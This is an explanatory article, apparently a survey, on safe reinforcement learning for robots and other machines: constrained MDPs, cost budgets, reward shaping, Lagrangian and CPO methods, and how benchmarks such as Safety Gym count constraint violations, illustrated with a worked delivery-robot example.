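# Lyapunov-Based and Risk-Sensitive Reward Shaping in Safe Reinforcement Learning, and How Often Constraints Are Violated

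## What problem do these methods address?

Safe reinforcement learning studies how a system can learn by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm, either while it learns or once it is in use. These systems are typically machines that move among people and equipment, such as robots, drones and self-driving cars. One family of methods uses Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities from control theory that track whether a system is settling towards its goal. Another uses risk measures, which judge behaviour by its worst outcomes instead of its average outcome. Researchers can build either one into the reward that the system learns from or into a restriction on what the system may do, and that choice largely determines what they can guarantee about the result.

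### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the learner, such as the software that steers a robot) acts in an environment. At each step, the agent observes the state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns the next state and a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. It can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action in each state. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters. One run from start to finish, such as a single delivery, is an episode.

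The agent's target is the return, the sum of all rewards from the present onwards, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return with γ = 0.9 and about 9.70 with γ = 0.99. The return matters because the reward for good behaviour often arrives late. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage and is low on battery. Hovering over a dense group of users earns the most reward now but may end the mission, while flying to a charger earns less now but more in total.

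The agent sees only the reward for the action it took, not which action would have been right, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. Commonly, it takes the action it currently rates highest most of the time and a random one with some small probability. A bad random action does no damage in a video game, but it may elsewhere. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe a factory robot arm that learns to assemble a new product and could, while experimenting, damage itself or the plant, or hurt people working nearby. Bista points out that a real drone cannot crash thousands of times to learn.

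Most experiments on safety take a standard learning algorithm and add something to it. A few names recur:

- An actor-critic method trains two estimators together: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates future reward and so supplies the signal for improving the actor.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, improves the policy in steps and caps how far each update may move the action probabilities.
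- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) pursues the same stability with less machinery. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, remove the incentive to push the ratio of new to old action probability outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is an actor-critic method whose actor gives a single action for each state, the one that the critic rates highest.
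- SAC (soft actor-critic) has a stochastic actor and rewards it for randomness as well as for success, which keeps it exploring.

TRPO and PPO need fresh experience for nearly every update, whereas DDPG and SAC can reuse old experience. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) note in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* that even fairly simple tasks can take millions of steps of data collection. On a physical machine, any of those steps could cause an accident.

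### Costs and budgets

The usual way to state a safety requirement is to keep it apart from the reward. A cost is a second signal that counts unwanted events, such as collisions or excessive force on a joint, and the budget d is the most cost allowed. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the task of maximising expected return while keeping expected total cost within the budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

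Here π is the policy, s and a are states and actions, r is the reward and c is the cost. E is the average over randomness in the environment and the policy. A task may have several costs, each with its own budget. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces the framework to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed it as the standard formalism for research on safe exploration, and papers as recent as *SGPC* (2026) still use it.

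To illustrate the formula, a delivery robot can take either of two routes to the same door. The short route passes through a crowded yard and has a 10% chance of a collision. The long route is slower and always incurs a minor cost, say for blocking a footpath.

| Route | Reward | Cost of one delivery | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 20 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 2 |
| Long | 8 | always 1 | 1 |

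Each delivery is one episode, and the figures are undiscounted totals for the episode. An agent that maximises reward alone takes the short route every time. Suppose the budget is 1.5. The short route exceeds it on average, while the long route stays within it. The best policy is to choose between the routes by tossing a fair coin, which gives a mean cost of exactly 1.5 and a mean reward of 9, one more than the long route earns. Kushwaha and colleagues recount Altman's general result that the best policy in a CMDP may have to be stochastic.

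Raising the budget to 2 makes the short route both permissible and optimal, although one delivery in ten still ends in a collision that costs ten times the budget. This is possible because the constraint limits only the average cost. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, stress that such a constraint is weaker than requiring safety at every time step, and that many CMDP algorithms offer nothing stronger. A violation can therefore mean that cost exceeds the budget on average, in one episode or at a single step, and a policy that meets one of these limits may still break another. A risk measure computed over the worst tenth of deliveries would distinguish the two routes, since all of those deliveries cost 20 on the short route.

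Researchers disagree about whether a positive budget makes sense. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable in a safety-critical task, and that using a positive budget, such as the 25 common in Safety Gymnasium (a set of simulated robot tasks), confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting. Its formulation fixes the budget at zero. This is convincing where cost marks a catastrophe, but it fits poorly where cost also covers wear or nuisance. In the delivery example, no policy can meet a budget of zero because both routes incur some cost, and the smallest budget that any policy can meet is 1.

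### Safety during training and safety after it

The formula does not specify when the policy must satisfy it. The weaker requirement is that only the final policy's cost must lie within the budget. The stronger requirement also covers every intermediate policy, so that the agent stays within its limits while it is still learning. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, treat this as the essential difference between general safe reinforcement learning and safe exploration.

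Which demand applies depends mainly on where the training happens. A crash in a simulator harms no one, and *SB-TRPO* aims only for a safe deployed policy, assuming that accidents in training are contained. Yang and colleagues argue that good simulators are scarce for robotics and driving, where the physics is complex and there is little task-specific data, so an agent has to do at least part of its learning in the real world. Ray and colleagues also expected training to move into the real world, because some things, such as how people interact with machines, are hard to simulate.

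At the start, the delivery robot has no estimate of how often the short route leads to a collision, and without other information it can get one only by driving that route. The probability of at least one collision in ten trial runs is about 65%. In the other 35% of cases, the robot completes all ten runs without a collision, which is evidence that the route is safe. This may be worse, because the robot will then take the route more often. With a budget of 1.5, any interim policy that takes the short route for more than half of its deliveries exceeds the budget on average. Training can therefore end at the optimal policy, which takes the short route for half of its deliveries, after violating the constraint for weeks.

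This conflict between exploring and staying safe occurs throughout the field. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that an agent often has to explore to learn what safe behaviour is. It also notes that many benchmark comparisons report the return and cost of the final policy, but that the average cost over the whole of training, a measure Achiam and Amodei proposed, is closer to the harm actually done. Wagener, Boots and Cheng still described safety during training as an open problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021). Their method interrupted the agent when an action looked too dangerous, and in their experiments it led to far fewer violations during training than standard constrained methods.

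Part of the problem lies in the most familiar technique, the Lagrangian method, which penalizes the agent for cost and raises the penalty while cost exceeds the limit. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) object that the resulting policy is safe only asymptotically, with little assurance about the policies produced during training.

### Three places where safety can enter

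A designer can build safety into the reward, the policy update, or a filter between the policy and the machine.

Changing the reward is the simplest option. The designer subtracts something for each collision, or adds a bonus when the robot moves towards a safer state, and any of the algorithms above then runs as before. But a penalty discourages harm without forbidding it. In Bista's example, a collision carries a penalty of 100, and the agent may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if its estimates are wrong. The agent also learns from a penalty only by receiving it, after the collision has happened. The penalty therefore does little to prevent the first accidents in training unless it also applies to earlier warning signs, such as driving too close to a wall.

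Methods that build safety into the policy update leave the reward unchanged and restrict which new policy may replace the old one. In constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, each update looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that are close to the current policy and have an estimated cost within the budget. Suppose the budget is 1.5 and the delivery robot now takes the short route 45% of the time, at a mean cost of 1.45. Moving to 60% would raise the mean reward to 9.2 but also the mean cost to 1.6, so the constrained update stops at 50%, where the mean cost reaches the budget.

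CPO relies on estimates from the old policy's experience, so it can overshoot. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far:

$$\text{expected cost of the new policy} \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here δ is the largest permitted distance between the old and new policies, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then following the old one. The bound is guaranteed to hold, but it is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the fraction is about 1,400 times ε, so even when ε is 0.01, the bound allows the new policy to exceed the budget by up to 14. The overshoot may be much smaller in practice.

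A safety filter changes neither the reward nor the learning algorithm. It checks each action the policy proposes and, if the action looks unsafe, replaces it with the nearest one judged safe before the machine carries it out. If the delivery robot is about to drive on while a pedestrian stands ahead, the filter brakes. This is the only one of the three options that can prevent a particular accident on the first day of training, and it suits limits that must hold at every moment, such as the maximum torque on a joint or the minimum distance to another car. However, it requires advance knowledge of which actions are unsafe. Yang and colleagues add that, to ensure safety, designers usually set these limits too tightly, which confines the agent to a small region and makes it overcautious.

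The three options can be combined, and papers do not always use distinct terms for them. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) lists reward shaping, constrained optimisation and shielding (a form of filtering) as separate techniques. Elsewhere, "shaping" often refers to all of them because each one shapes behaviour. Chow and colleagues use "cost-shaping" for an extra term that they add to the constraint cost, rather than the reward, to construct a Lyapunov function. Strictly, reward shaping means adding terms to the reward to steer learning. A constrained update or a filter may change the agent's behaviour just as much, but it leaves the reward unchanged.

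## How is a constraint violation counted?

Whether a method appears to keep an agent within its limits depends on what the experimenters count. They may look only at the average cost of the finished policy, at how many of its episodes exceed the cost limit, or at every violation during training. These measures all use the cost that the simulator returns at each step.

### How the standard simulators produce cost

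Many published results come from two related sets of simulated robot tasks. OpenAI launched the older one in November 2019, and the launch post, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), gives its purpose as measuring progress towards agents that stay within safety limits while they learn. In Safety Gym a robot crosses a cluttered arena to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Ray and colleagues built in five kinds of danger:

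- hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter
- vases, which stand for fragile objects
- pillars, which are fixed obstacles
- gremlins, which are moving objects
- buttons that are the wrong ones to press.

In the benchmark tasks, the cost is 1 on any step in which the robot does something unsafe, even if it does two unsafe things at once, and 0 otherwise. Total cost therefore measures the duration of violations more than their severity. For example, ten steps inside a hazard add 10 to the total, while a hard one-step collision with a pillar adds 1.

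Every episode in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym experiments lasts 1,000 steps. A violation does not end the episode, so its cost can reach 1,000. Safety Gym sets no cost limit. Ray and colleagues chose the now common limit of 25 for their experiments, which allows unsafe behaviour on 2.5% of steps.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite, keeping the hazards and obstacles and adding speed limits for walking, hopping and swimming robots. According to the *Safe Velocity* page of its documentation, the cost is 1 for every step above the limit, and the limit is half the top speed that an unconstrained PPO agent reaches after a million steps of training. An agent that ignores the limit breaks it on almost every step. Unconstrained PPO, for example, has a mean cost of about 944 per episode with the four-legged "ant" robot. Ji and colleagues also use a budget of 25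 and often report cost as a multiple of it, so a mean cost of 37.6 becomes 1.50, and any figure above 1 means the agent exceeds the budget on average.

The budget of 25 does not always mean 25 unsafe steps. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster benchmark modelled on Safety-Gymnasium, also uses 25, but some of its costs are graded. In one type of hazard, the cost grows as the robot nears the centre, so a robot halfway in incurs half the full cost.

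Violation totals can also mislead when episodes vary in length. In some walking tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, whether or not it has broken a limit. If it falls after 20 steps, 15 of them unsafe, the episode's total is 15, which is well within a budget of 25 even though the robot was unsafe for three quarters of the time.

### Measuring the finished policy

The most common test runs the final policy for N episodes, adds up the cost C of each one, and compares the mean with the budget:

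$$\hat{J}_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i \le d$$

This matches the constraint in a CMDP and, like that constraint, can hide rare high costs. With a budget of 2.5, the delivery robot's short route satisfies the constraint because its mean cost is 2, even though one delivery in ten has a cost of 20.

The share of episodes over budget exposes this:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i > d]$$

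The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The short route exceeds the budget in 10% of episodes, the long route in 0%, and a fair coin toss between them in 5%. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) constrains this share directly, to at most 2%. This is equivalent to keeping the value-at-risk, the cost that only a fraction α of episodes exceed, within the budget when α is 0.02.

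However, the share does not depend on the size of each violation. If a collision cost 2,000 instead of 20, the short route would still score 10%. A policy that costs 2.6 on every delivery would score 100%, although it exceeds the budget by only 0.1 each time. Conditional value-at-risk, the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, does depend on size.

Both estimates also depend on how many episodes the experimenters run. With ten test deliveries on the short route, there is a 26% chance of two or more collisions. The measured mean is then at least 4, and a policy that meets the budget appears to fail. Ji and colleagues evaluate each policy over ten iterations, and Tomilin and colleagues average over 128 episodes.

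To compare tasks with different levels of danger, Ray and colleagues rescale the overshoot, the amount by which mean cost exceeds the budget, by that of unconstrained PPO:

$$\text{normalised violation} = \frac{\max(0,\ \hat{J}_C - d)}{\hat{J}_C^{\text{PPO}} - d}$$

If the limit is 25 unsafe steps, a policy that takes 35 scores 0.1 when PPO takes 125, but 0.5 when PPO takes 45. The policy exceeds the limit by ten steps in both cases, yet its score is five times worse on the task where PPO takes fewer unsafe steps, so these scores are better for comparing algorithms than for judging absolute harm.

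### Adding up the harm done in training

None of these measures covers accidents during training. The average cost over the whole of training, known as the cost rate, does:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total steps during training}}$$

With episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, a run whose average episode met the budget has a cost rate of at most 0.025. Tomilin and colleagues instead count only the cost above the budget. Their cumulative violation is

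$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,T}\int_0^T \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\ 0\big)\,dt$$

where T is the length of training and Ĉ(t) is the mean episode cost measured after t steps. A score of 0 means that the measured mean never exceeded the budget. A score of 0.5 means that, averaged over the whole of training, the overshoot was half the budget.

Three invented training runs show how the two measures differ. The budget is 2.5, every delivery takes the same number of steps, and a robot at the start of training can do worse than it would on either route.

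| Run | Mean cost per delivery in six equal stretches of training | Average over training | CumViol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5, 2, 2 | 4.83 | 1.00 |
| B | 5, 3, 2.5, 2, 2, 2 | 2.75 | 0.20 |
| C | 0, 6, 0, 6, 2.5, 2 | 2.75 | 0.47 |

All three runs end at a mean cost of 2, so a table of final results would show no difference between them. Run A's overshoot was five times that of run B. Runs B and C have the same total cost and cost rate, but C's cost repeatedly rose above the budget and fell back below it, and its cumulative violation is more than twice B's.

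Ray and colleagues concede that the cost rate does not distinguish a steady run from one that swings widely. They still prefer it to counting only the excess over the budget, because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal risk, whether above or below the budget. This argument is persuasive when each unit of cost is an injury or a broken part. CumViol is 0 both for a run that causes no harm and for one that stays within budget at a cost of 2.4 throughout. CumViol suits cases where the budget marks a real threshold, such as a tolerable amount of wear.

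Longer training makes a method look better on both measures. If run A continued at a cost of 2 for another six stretches, its CumViol would fall from 1.00 to 0.50, even though the earlier accidents still happened. CumViol also misses what the mean misses, so a robot that took the short route every day would score 0. It is also based on evaluations of the policy, whereas Ray and colleagues recommend counting everything the agent did in training. The two can differ if the evaluation leaves out the agent's random exploratory actions.

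### Unbroken runs of unsafe steps

Two episodes with the same total cost can also differ in how that cost is spread over time. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* compares two paths around a forbidden zone with similar total cost. The agent stays inside the zone for eight consecutive steps on one path and for at most three at a time on the other. The paper treats the longer stay as worse because prolonged violations do more harm than occasional ones, and because brief crossings teach the agent more about where the boundary lies.

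The paper's metric, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode and divides it by the episode's length. It then keeps the largest value in each batch of episodes collected between policy updates, and averages over batches:

$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{\text{longest unsafe run in } \tau}{\text{length of } \tau}\right]$$

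Here D is a batch and τ is an episode in it. If both example episodes last 50 steps, they score 0.16 and 0.06. The paper reports EMCC separately for each third of training because the agent usually explores most early on. EMCC can also average only the worst batches, such as the worst tenth.

EMCC can distinguish between methods with the same cost rate. On the hardest level of Circle2D, a small navigation task that comes with the paper, CPO and WCSAC (a version of SAC that limits the average cost of the worst episodes) both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. EMCC also corrects for episodes that end early, because it is divided by episode length. On a hopping task, TRPO with the Lagrangian method had a lower episode cost early in training than SAC-LB (SAC with a barrier penalty), partly because TRPO's episodes were shorter,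 but its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76.

The second comparison is less reliable than the first. TRPO and CPO collected ten episodes per batch on these tasks and the SAC variants collected one, and the largest of ten values tends to exceed a single value even if the behaviour is identical. This bias could account for some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.76, but it cannot explain CPO's better score on Circle2D, where it makes CPO look worse.

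A low EMCC does not mean the policy is safe, either. On one Circle2D level, TRPO with the Lagrangian method learned to drive straight through the forbidden zone. Its final mean cost was 9 against a budget of 5, yet its EMCC in the last two thirds of training was 0.18, the lowest of the five methods. That score corresponds to nine consecutive unsafe steps in a 50-step episode. The agent broke the limit every time but took the shortest way across. The metric is most useful where harm builds up with exposure, as with an overheating motor, and least useful for collisions, where a single unsafe step can do the harm.

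### How averages hide unsafe runs

Training also depends on chance. A random seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and it affects the initial network, the exploratory actions and often the layout of the arena. Researchers therefore repeat each experiment with several seeds and usually report the mean. Suppose nine of ten seeds each produce a delivery robot with a mean cost of 1, and the tenth produces one with a mean cost of 14. The average is 2.3, within the budget of 2.5, but the tenth robot's mean cost is more than five times the budget.

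The share of safe seeds makes such failures visible. For K seeds, with Ĵ the final mean cost of each,

$$\text{safe seeds} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{J}_{C,k} \le d\big]$$

which gives 90% in the example. Tangri and Calliess use a stricter relative of this measure. They take each seed's share of episodes over budget, average it over the second half of training, and call the seed safe if the result is at most 2%. In one of their comparisons, on a small grid world with icy tiles, a CVaR-based version of CPO averaged exactly 2.0% over 30 seeds. Only 53% of the seeds were safe. The share of safe seeds does not show how badly the others failed, so it needs the size of the violation beside it.

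It also needs enough seeds. If one seed in ten goes wrong, a set of three will include no bad seeds 73% of the time, and both Ray and colleagues and the EMCC paper used three. Tomilin and colleagues measured how the number of seeds affects uncertainty by training every method with 20 seeds. The 95% confidence interval for the mean score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

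Averaged curves have the same defect. If one seed's cost alternates 0, 4, 0, 4 while another's alternates 4, 0, 4, 0, their average is a flat line at 2, although each run is over budget half the time. Smoothing can also hide violations within a single run. A five-point moving average turns costs of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 into 2. The order of calculation matters too. In the ten-seed example, the overshoot of the average is 0, but the average of the ten overshoots is 1.15. Anyone computing cumulative violation should therefore calculate it for each seed before averaging.

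To capture instability late in training, Tangri and Calliess report what they call jitter, the standard deviation of a seed's violation rate over the second half of training:

$$\hat{\sigma} = \text{standard deviation of } \hat{p}(t) \text{ for } T/2 \le t \le T$$

When jitter is high, the safety of the final policy depends partly on when training stops. But a policy can have low jitter and still violate the constraint too often. In a battery-limited walking task, a version of CPO settled at a violation rate of 3.0% with jitter of just 0.4 percentage points, and all 30 seeds were above the 2% limit.

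### Why a budget of 25 differs from a budget of zero

Very different policies can have the same mean cost. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, one policy might spend 25 steps in a hazard in every episode, while another might be safe in 39 episodes out of 40 and unsafe for all 1,000 steps of the remaining one. Both average 25 and satisfy the constraint.

When the budget is zero, the mean, the share of episodes over budget and the step-by-step count all impose the same requirement. Cost is never negative, so its mean can be zero only if essentially every episode has zero cost. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15, as Tomilin and colleagues do in one experiment, only tightens the limit on average cost, whereas a budget of zero effectively forbids any cost. Scores that divide by the budget, such as CumViol and the multiples in Safety-Gymnasium, are undefined at zero, so researchers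 have to report raw costs or violation rates instead.

A ban is also harder to verify. If a policy completes 128 test episodes without any cost, its true rate of unsafe episodes could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. With only ten such episodes, the rate could be as high as about 26%.

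## Can a change of reward make a policy obey a constraint?

Whether changing the reward can keep a policy within its budget depends on the kind of change. Potential-based shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, so it cannot enforce a budget. A penalty on cost changes the best policy, but a fixed penalty may not single out the policy that the budget requires.

### Potential-based shaping

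Careless bonuses can teach the wrong behaviour. If a designer pays the delivery robot for each step towards the door and charges nothing for stepping back, the robot can earn more by going back and forth than by delivering. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid this, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer picks a potential Φ, a number for each state that is higher where the prospects look better. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

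$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that this extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the potential. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added term can make an inferior policy look best in some task.

The proof adds up the extra reward over an episode that visits states s₀ to s_T:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

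Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If Φ is zero in every terminal state, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's choices do not affect where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that never ends, the last term, γ^TΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero as T grows, provided Φ is bounded and γ is below 1.

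For the delivery robot, let γ = 1 and let Φ be 3 at the depot, 1 in the yard, 6 on the long route and 0 at the door.

| Route | Original return | Added on leaving the depot | Added on reaching the door | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | −2 | −1 | 7 |
| Long | 8 | +3 | −6 | 5 |

The robot gains 3 when it sets out on the long route and loses 6 at the door. Both routes' returns fall by 3, so the short route's return is still higher by 2. No choice of Φ can close that gap, so potential-based shaping cannot by itself make an unconstrained learner stay within a budget of 1.5. It could still prevent some early accidents, because the bonus of 3 encourages the robot to try the long route first. That effect fades as the robot's estimates of the full returns improve.

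The condition on terminal states is easy to break by accident. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that it also applies to the last state of an episode cut short by a time limit. If time runs out while the robot is on the long route and Φ stays at 6, the robot keeps a bonus of 3 even though it hasn't made the delivery.

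### When shaping speeds up learning

Many algorithms store Q-values, estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values include the potential. This kind of shaping is therefore equivalent to choosing different initial Q-values, and even good initial values can conflict with the learner's other settings.

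Müller and Kudenko demonstrated such a clash on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal values as the potential. Learners whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 failed to converge within 100,000 steps, while one that started at 0 converged quickly. They propose adding a suitable constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill, only two of the constants they tried worked reliably.

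Designing a useful potential normally takes knowledge of the task, and recent work tries to automate it. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the learner's current value estimates by a factor η and uses the result as the potential, which sped up training across 40 Atari games. The convergence proof requires η to be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is never more than 1, yet the best setting across the games was about 2. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a small vision-language model to pick which of two images is closer to the goal, and fits a potential to its choices. Wrong choices reduce the speed-up but don't change which policy is best, so a small model that makes mistakes is still usable.

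Preserving the best policy does not guarantee faster learning. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested three earlier policy-preserving methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards. None beat a plain exploration bonus, but their own method did, by using the critic to correct the bonus only where it would change which action is best. They also prove that some policy-preserving rewards do not have the potential-based form. This is compatible with the 1999 result, which concerns terms that must preserve the best policy whatever the task is.

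### Penalties and the mixed policy

A penalty replaces the reward r with r − λc, where λ is the penalty weight. The short route is then worth 10 − 2λ and the long route 8 − λ, so the choice flips at λ = 2. To see whether a penalty can produce the fifty-fifty mix that earns 9 within a budget of 1.5, let p be the share of deliveries by the short route. The mean reward is 8 + 2p, the mean cost is 1 + p, and the penalised value is

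$$(8+2p) - \lambda(1+p) = (8-\lambda) + (2-\lambda)\,p$$

This is a straight line in p, so its maximum lies at one end unless the line is flat.

| λ | Short route is worth | Long route is worth | Best choice | Mean cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | always short | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | any mix | 1 to 2 | 8 to 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | always long | 1 | 8 |

Any weight below 2 produces a policy that exceeds the budget, and any weight above 2 produces one that is too cautious. At exactly 2, every mix has the same total reward, so maximizing reward does not single out the mix that meets the budget.

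The weight of 2 is still informative, because it is the amount of reward gained from each extra unit of budget. Adding the weighted budget back to the penalised value gives 6 + 2 × 1.5 = 9, exactly the constrained optimum. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) explain that this match holds for CMDPs in general. They stress, however, that the right weight is enough to find the best achievable reward but not to find the policy that earns it.

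Their example is an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible at a base between them. If the weights on both regions are below 1, the agent returns to base as often as it can. If either weight exceeds 1, it stays in the region with the larger weight. If both equal 1, all policies score equally. Such ties should be common, because an unconstrained task always has a deterministic best policy. Wherever the constrained optimum has to be stochastic, other policies must therefore tie with it at the right weight. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, conclude more generally that a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express a broad class of goals that includes constrained tasks.

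### How the Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty

The Lagrangian method searches for the weight during training instead of asking the designer to choose it. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its mean cost, Ĵ.
2. Update the weight to λ + K(Ĵ − d), or to zero if that is negative. Here d is the budget and K is a step size.
3. Improve the policy using the reward r − λc.

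Suppose the delivery robot starts with λ = 0 and K = 0.6, and fully adapts to each new λ. On the short route it is 0.5 over budget, so λ rises by 0.3 per round. The robot takes this route for seven rounds, until λ reaches 2.1. It then switches to the long route, λ falls to 1.8, and it switches back. From then on it alternates between the short route, with a mean cost of 2, and the long route, with a mean cost of 1.

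Over many rounds, the average cost approaches 1.5 and the average reward approaches 9. Because λ started at zero and was never clipped there, it equals K times the total overspend so far. It never exceeds 2.1, so the total overspend never exceeds 3.5, and after 100 rounds the average cost is at most 0.035 over budget. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that if λ keeps updating, the long-run average meets the constraint with probability one, and the reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount that shrinks with the step size.

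However, the guarantee covers the whole sequence of policies, not the last one. Stopping training after an arbitrary round gives a policy that either exceeds the constraint's limit or is too cautious. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train a policy that takes λ as an input and continue to update λ after deployment. Choosing at random from all the past policies would also work, but with neural networks it requires storing every version.

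In practice, a policy takes many updates to adjust to a new weight, which makes the swings larger. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained the policy and weight together on the two-region task, λ crossed the critical value after about 382,000 updates and kept rising until the policy switched at about 390,000.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, adapt the method to actor-critic learning. Their algorithm, RCPO, trains one critic on the penalised reward. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. RCPO uses a discounted sum of penalties to train the critic, but updates λ using the original constraint, which may be an average or a probability of failure. They prove that training converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint, provided that every local minimum of the discounted penalty does too. Such proofs rely on λ changing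 slowly, and Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with fixed weights on six simulated robots, with average motor torque limited to 25%. The table gives final torque, with reward in brackets.

| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
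|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% (94) | 32.8% (17) | 2.4% (12) | 24.0% (73) |
| Walker | 24.6% (3,364) | 13.6% (824) | 17.8% (266) | 25.2% (592) |
| Hopper | 31.5% (2,611) | 15.7% (866) | 14.3% (329) | 26.0% (1,139) |
| Humanoid | 28.6% (617) | 28.5% (1,152) | 30.5% (119) | 24.3% (606) |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8% (2,990) | 13.9% (0) | 13.9% (−2) | 26.7% (1,547) |
| Ant | 36.7% (1,313) | 16.6% (1,012) | 16.7% (957) | 15.2% (1,032) |

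No fixed weight suited every robot. A weight of 0.1 was too weak for the swimmer, but so strong for the half-cheetah that the agent earned nothing. RCPO came much closer to the limit on most robots, but it ended slightly over on three, while the weight of 0.1 exceeded the limit on only two. On the walker, the agent with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much as RCPO. The humanoid used more torque with a weight of 100 than with no penalty. An exact optimiser could not do that, so the learner must have failed to find the best policy for that reward.

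The learned weight had a clearer advantage in power plant control. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), it produced the fewest violations, while fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 left violation costs high. But the controller still violated its temperature constraints early in training, before the weight had grown.

### Damping the oscillation

Stooke and colleagues trace the oscillation to the update rule, which adds up past excess. Control engineers call this integral control, and it is prone to overshoot. The weight rises as long as cost is over budget, so it peaks just as cost returns to the budget, and then pushes cost well below it.

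The delivery robot shows this exactly if it changes p gradually. Let x = p − 0.5 be the excess over the budget, and let m be the speed at which the policy responds. The slope of the penalised value is 2 − λ, so in continuous time

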